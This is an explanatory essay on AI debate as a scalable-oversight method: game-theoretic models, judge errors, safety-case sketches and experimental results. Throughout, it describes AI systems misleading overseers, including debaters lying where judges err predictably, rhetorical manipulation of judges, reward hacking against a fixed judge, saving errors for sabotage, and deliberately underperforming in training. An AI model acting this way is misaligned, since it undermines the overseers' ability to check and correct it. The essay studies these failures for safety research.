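A low confidence report works much like a request for oversight, so the model's rates can illustrate what this incentive might do in the warehouse. If the robot asked about 44 percent of damaged racks and 1.7 percent of sound ones, 92 percent of its requests would be genuine, so a request would still be a credible warning. But when the robot didn't ask, there would still be a 20 percent chance that the rack was damaged, compared with zero under honest requests. The operator would let those grasps go ahead, and the team's gain would fall from 96 to about 38. If the robot always bluffed,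 it would never ask. In the equilibria where agents understate their chances, requests become misleading because many of them concern safe work.

Rewarding the agent for asking would remove its reason to stay silent, but could produce the false alarms that do the most harm in the warehouse. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* therefore scores agents on both the share of necessary questions they ask and the share of their questions that are necessary, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

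## Debate before a judge who errs

A warning helps an overseer only if she can tell whether the action is dangerous, and with complicated work she often can't. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who couldn't find the answer herself could still pick the honest side.

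### Two debaters and a judge

For example, one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

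Debate is a zero-sum game. The debaters are the principals, and the judge is their intermediary because her verdict on their arguments determines their payoffs. Training rewards the winner, so the designers want a game in which the debaters answer correctly in every equilibrium.

In a simple version, each debater chooses which of two answers to defend, and each wins half the time if they choose the same one. Let w be the chance that a debater who defends the truth beats one who defends the false answer. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium if w is at least one half. If the judge's verdict flips at random with probability e, the honest side's chance of winning becomes

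(1−e)w + e(1−w) = ½ + (1−2e)(w − ½).

Random flips in the judge's verdicts shrink the advantage of honesty but never reverse it, as long as the flip probability e is below one half. If an otherwise perfect judge flips 30 percent of her verdicts, an honest debater still beats a liar 70 percent of the time. Both debaters therefore give the true answer, so the winning answer is true even when she flips the verdict.

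Suppose another judge decides 90 percent of questions correctly and is predictably wrong about the rest. She makes fewer mistakes, but debaters who know which questions she gets wrong do better to lie about them. The incentive to be honest therefore depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether debaters can predict her errors.

### Checking one step of a long argument

Theorists usually model human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers any question put to it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a procedure that would give the right answer if people judged every step, but has far too many steps for people to judge them all. One debater, Alice, writes out all the steps. The other, Bob, points to one he thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step. The number of human answers needed does not grow with the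 length of the argument.

People often disagree, so Alice can also give probabilities. In a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, she might exclude a study and predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than Kδ. Averages are stable in this sense. If each of 100 people has a 1 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, the average share who say yes moves by at most one percentage point. But a procedure that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even would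 be right only 57 percent of the time.

The full procedure must be right more than two-thirds of the time, so it stays right more than half the time as long as Kδ is at most 1/6. The error δ in each answer's probability can therefore be up to 8 percentage points if K is 2, but only 0.17 points if K is 100. The number of human answers also grows with K². Even with K = 1, the published protocol asks people about the disputed step roughly 20 million times, though a tighter proof might require far fewer.

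A judge may need to read only a little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that she can decide a debate about a calculation done by a circuit with a million logic gates by inspecting about 23 bits. But this makes each bit more important. If she misreads each one independently 1 percent of the time, she has a 21 percent chance of misreading at least one.

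The Lipschitz condition covers small errors in all the answers, but not a question that most people get wrong, because the probability for that question is far off. The 2024 paper leaves that case open. Its theorems also treat the human answers as the standard of correctness, so a perfect debate would reproduce any mistake that people share. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise models human judgment as an oracle.

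### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step may be impractical, so in other protocols Alice splits a claim into parts and the debate continues with only one of them. This lets her hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her ten statements is false. But to identify which one, he would have to find a factor, which can be infeasible.

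In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob gives probabilities instead of choosing a statement to attack. In this example, he says that exactly one of the ten statements is false and each is 90 percent likely to be true. Alice must then pick a statement and say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. If she can't locate the factor either, she will probably pick a true statement, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that statement's range in the same way, his next estimate is off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so hiding the flaw earns her very little.

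Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided each claim splits into a few parts. One factor in the computation he needs is 2^(3n), where n is the number of parts, and for ten parts this is about a billion.

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, even if the errors are related. A July 2026 revision corrected a flaw in the original definition that had invalidated the main theorem.

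For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. The drug loses its majority only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If two of the eight, chosen at random each time, were wrong, each study would be wrong a quarter of the time and the majority would always be lost, so ρ is 4. If each of the eight is wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority is lost at most 20 percent of the time, or about 6 percent if the errors are independent. An argument whose twenty steps must all be right is much less stable, with a ρ of 20. At the same 5 percent error rate, it could fail every time, because a different step could be wrong each time.

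An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Bob can defeat such an argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts, so Alice can lose even if she is right. If she is wrong, he can defeat her on average whether or not her argument is stable.

The reward for honesty also becomes very small in long debates. An honest Alice with a stable argument is sure of an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, this is 1/256, while the payoff from the final round alone can be as high as 1. The theorem would then guarantee that Alice answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly in equilibrium only if she has a stable argument that she can fully answer on all but about 4 questions in 100,000. Small errors in the payoffs could easily outweigh such a small reward.

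### Random and shared errors

Asking several judges can reduce errors. If eleven independent judges are each wrong 30 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 8 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30 percent of the time. The table shows two other cases with the same average error rate.

| How the judges err | One judge is wrong | Majority of eleven is wrong |
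|---|---|---|
| Independently, with the same error rate on every question | 30% | 8% |
| All give the same answer to 70% of questions, and err independently on the rest | 30% | 23% |
| All give the same answer to every question | 30% | 30% |
| Half the questions mislead 60% of judges, and the rest mislead nobody | 30% | 38% |

When a question misleads most people, a large jury does worse than a single judge, because adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely.

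AI judges are closer to the middle rows than to the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in juries made up of copies of one model. On one benchmark, it was between 0.66 and 0.71 for one family of models, close to the 0.7 in the table's second row, and above 0.94 for another. Juries that combined different model families also did worse than independent errors would predict. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

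Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's 2025 post about systematic error, argued that the cause of an error affects whether it is random. Tired or hurried judges may make fairly random mistakes, but manipulation produces mistakes in a direction the manipulator chose. Debaters have a strong incentive to look for errors they can produce through manipulation.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

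*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to handle shared errors without knowing where they are. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can also choose a set of questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. The set can contain at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each comes up. This resembles Eliaz's allowance for a fixed number of faulty players, except that the limit applies to answers instead of people.

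Suppose Alice's statement is false but people's mistakes make it look true. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob can choose exactly those questions and correct the answers. He does this to win the debate, whether or not he cares about the truth.

Alice can lose even when her statement is true, because Bob can change the answers to a fraction ε of questions. Suppose ε is 1 percent and her only evidence depends on a type of question that makes up 0.4 percent of the total. Bob changes those answers and she loses. If she has three separate lines of evidence, each sufficient by itself and each relying on a different 0.4 percent of questions, Bob can block only two of them, and she wins with the third. In general, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when every set of changes Bob could make leaves at least one working argument for her statement.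 Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

Bob can't write down his decision for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a human answer is needed, Cliff says whether Bob may replace it. Resetting Cliff after each question keeps his choices consistent, and a test on randomly drawn questions shows whether he stays within the limit. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

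### The questions that debaters choose

A limit of 1 percent means little until someone specifies which questions to count. For example, people might get 80 percent of one strange type of question wrong and all other questions right. Irving distinguishes between a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face, and the questions that trained debaters end up asking. The two may differ greatly.

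| Share of questions that are of the strange type | Human error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (everyday questions) | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 60% (debaters steer towards them) | 48% |

People seem very reliable when answering everyday questions, but nearly half of their answers in debates are wrong. Irving warns that a low error rate on a natural distribution is therefore not enough to make debate safe.

If we measure Bob's allowance over everyday questions, he could replace every answer of the strange type, since doing so would use only half of it. He could then correct all the errors, but he could also give false answers to the 60 percent of debate questions that are of this type, and Alice would often lose with a good argument. If we measure the allowance over the questions asked in debates, it would be far too small to correct a 48 percent error rate. Designers can at least observe the distribution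 of debate questions by watching trained debaters, while they may not know the distribution of everyday questions.

One of Wei Dai's two objections in the comments was that nobody can measure ε by experiment when many questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time could sometimes produce better answers for comparison, provided the designers know the distribution. If such a team checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, the error rate would be below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the check would miss any mistakes that the experts share.

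Irving's other suggestion was to choose ε based on competitiveness, raising it until debate becomes less useful for the task and then lowering it slightly. He called this option less than ideal. It would show how much error a useful system can tolerate, but not whether people's actual error rate is below that level.

Dai also asked which questions have an argument that can survive the changes. His example was a debate about whether a computer program ever stops running, with an oracle that answers such questions. If every program counts equally, the answers relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could rewrite all of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this objection. The examples above suggest that claims supported by many separate pieces of evidence are the most likely to survive, but nobody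 has shown how many important questions involve such claims.

### Where the judge fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and learns through debate. It makes four main claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
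- In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate from rising during use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Human judgment matters most for the second claim. In the sketch, random errors should average out over training, so only systematic errors need a limit. Researchers could test people for these in trial debates on subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, though people may make different mistakes on other subjects. During training, a model would imitate the human judges, and its systematic errors would also need a limit. The sketch also requires that small changes in the judges' answers not change the result. UK AISI had no evidence for this and left that part of the argument blank.

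The fourth claim goes from a guarantee about incentives to a guarantee about outcomes, and it depends on whether the system's errors are independent. Suppose sabotaging a research project takes ten bad actions out of 1,000, and the average error rate is 0.1 percent. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If the system can save its errors for the same project, the average rate shows only that the chance is at most 10 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance is more than half even if errors are independent.

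UK AISI therefore assumes that every error has the worst possible effect, and it limits the setting to work where a few errors do little damage. It doesn't think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible with current techniques. Another major gap is that nobody knows how to ensure that the debaters don't deliberately avoid good strategies during training. Doing so would undermine the first claim.

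### How people judge debates

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the two main studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. In settings closer to those where the judge sees everything, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters revealing evidence rather than exposing bad arguments.

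A later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), looked at judges' prior beliefs by asking people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. With debate, people were right 70.1 percent of the time, and AI judges imitating people with similar views were right 78.5 percent of the time.

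In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated more specific claims, and other AI models judged the same debates. The models in the table were not given a particular belief beforehand.

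| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people in debates is statistically significant, but they started below the 50 percent that guessing would achieve. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged individually, too few for a final score of 57.6 percent to be clearly better than guessing. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the final debate and consultancy scores about a quarter of the time. The evidence that debate corrects false beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people reliable judges.

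Voting helped more than discussion, which left people's accuracy almost unchanged. In panels of seven copies of the same AI model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1 and 27.8 percent. This supports using varied judges, even though variety doesn't make their errors independent.

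People may also defer to the AI system they are supposed to check. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a language model. They were right 69 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they also saw one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. In the main experiment, which did not use debate, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

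### What debaters can exploit

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway judges when the evidence stayed the same. Each of 369 human judges read one of 68 debates based on four detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. On average, these methods shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whichever suspect it accused.

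In the simple game described earlier, a shift of that size could make lying the better strategy. An honest side that would win 55 percent of plain debates would win about 46 percent against a manipulative liar. An honest debater could use the same methods, and the two effects might cancel out, but the experiment never had both sides use them.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the result overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It may not overstate the effect of trained debaters, since training also selects for whatever sways the judge. Only 30 percent of people identified the manipulative side, and those who did were less likely to agree with it.

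Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so two of them may have been harder. Designers can remove a real order effect by running each debate in both orders, but a bias towards arguments that merely sound expert is much harder to remove.

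AI judges have similar weaknesses, and a critic doesn't always help them. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged. The judge's score measured its accuracy on both right and wrong solutions. In three pairs, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge often summarised its claims without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pair.

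### Training against a fixed judge

A judge's errors matter more during training, because the debaters have thousands of attempts to discover them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. They averaged eight verdicts on every solution, which reduces random error but not systematic error. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

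The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the true answers. It also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it declined. Designers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so a stable result matters more than the extra two points.

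But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its replies became much longer and it won almost every debate, even against correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Debate reduced the other systematic error only after the researchers added this limit.

These experiments used ordinary arguments and critiques, not the protocol in which Bob gives probabilities. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow that protocol on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent in the main run, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The prover often split a claim into parts that had little to do with the claim.

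Guan and Hou conclude from this failure that an equilibrium can exist even when training can't reach it, but they don't think it refutes the theory. Their setup also differed from the theoretical game. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of to win, kept the debates shallow, and used other AI models, whose verdicts were noisy, to judge the final claims. The failure is weak evidence about larger models, but the first claim in UK AISI's safety case still lacks experimental support for this protocol.
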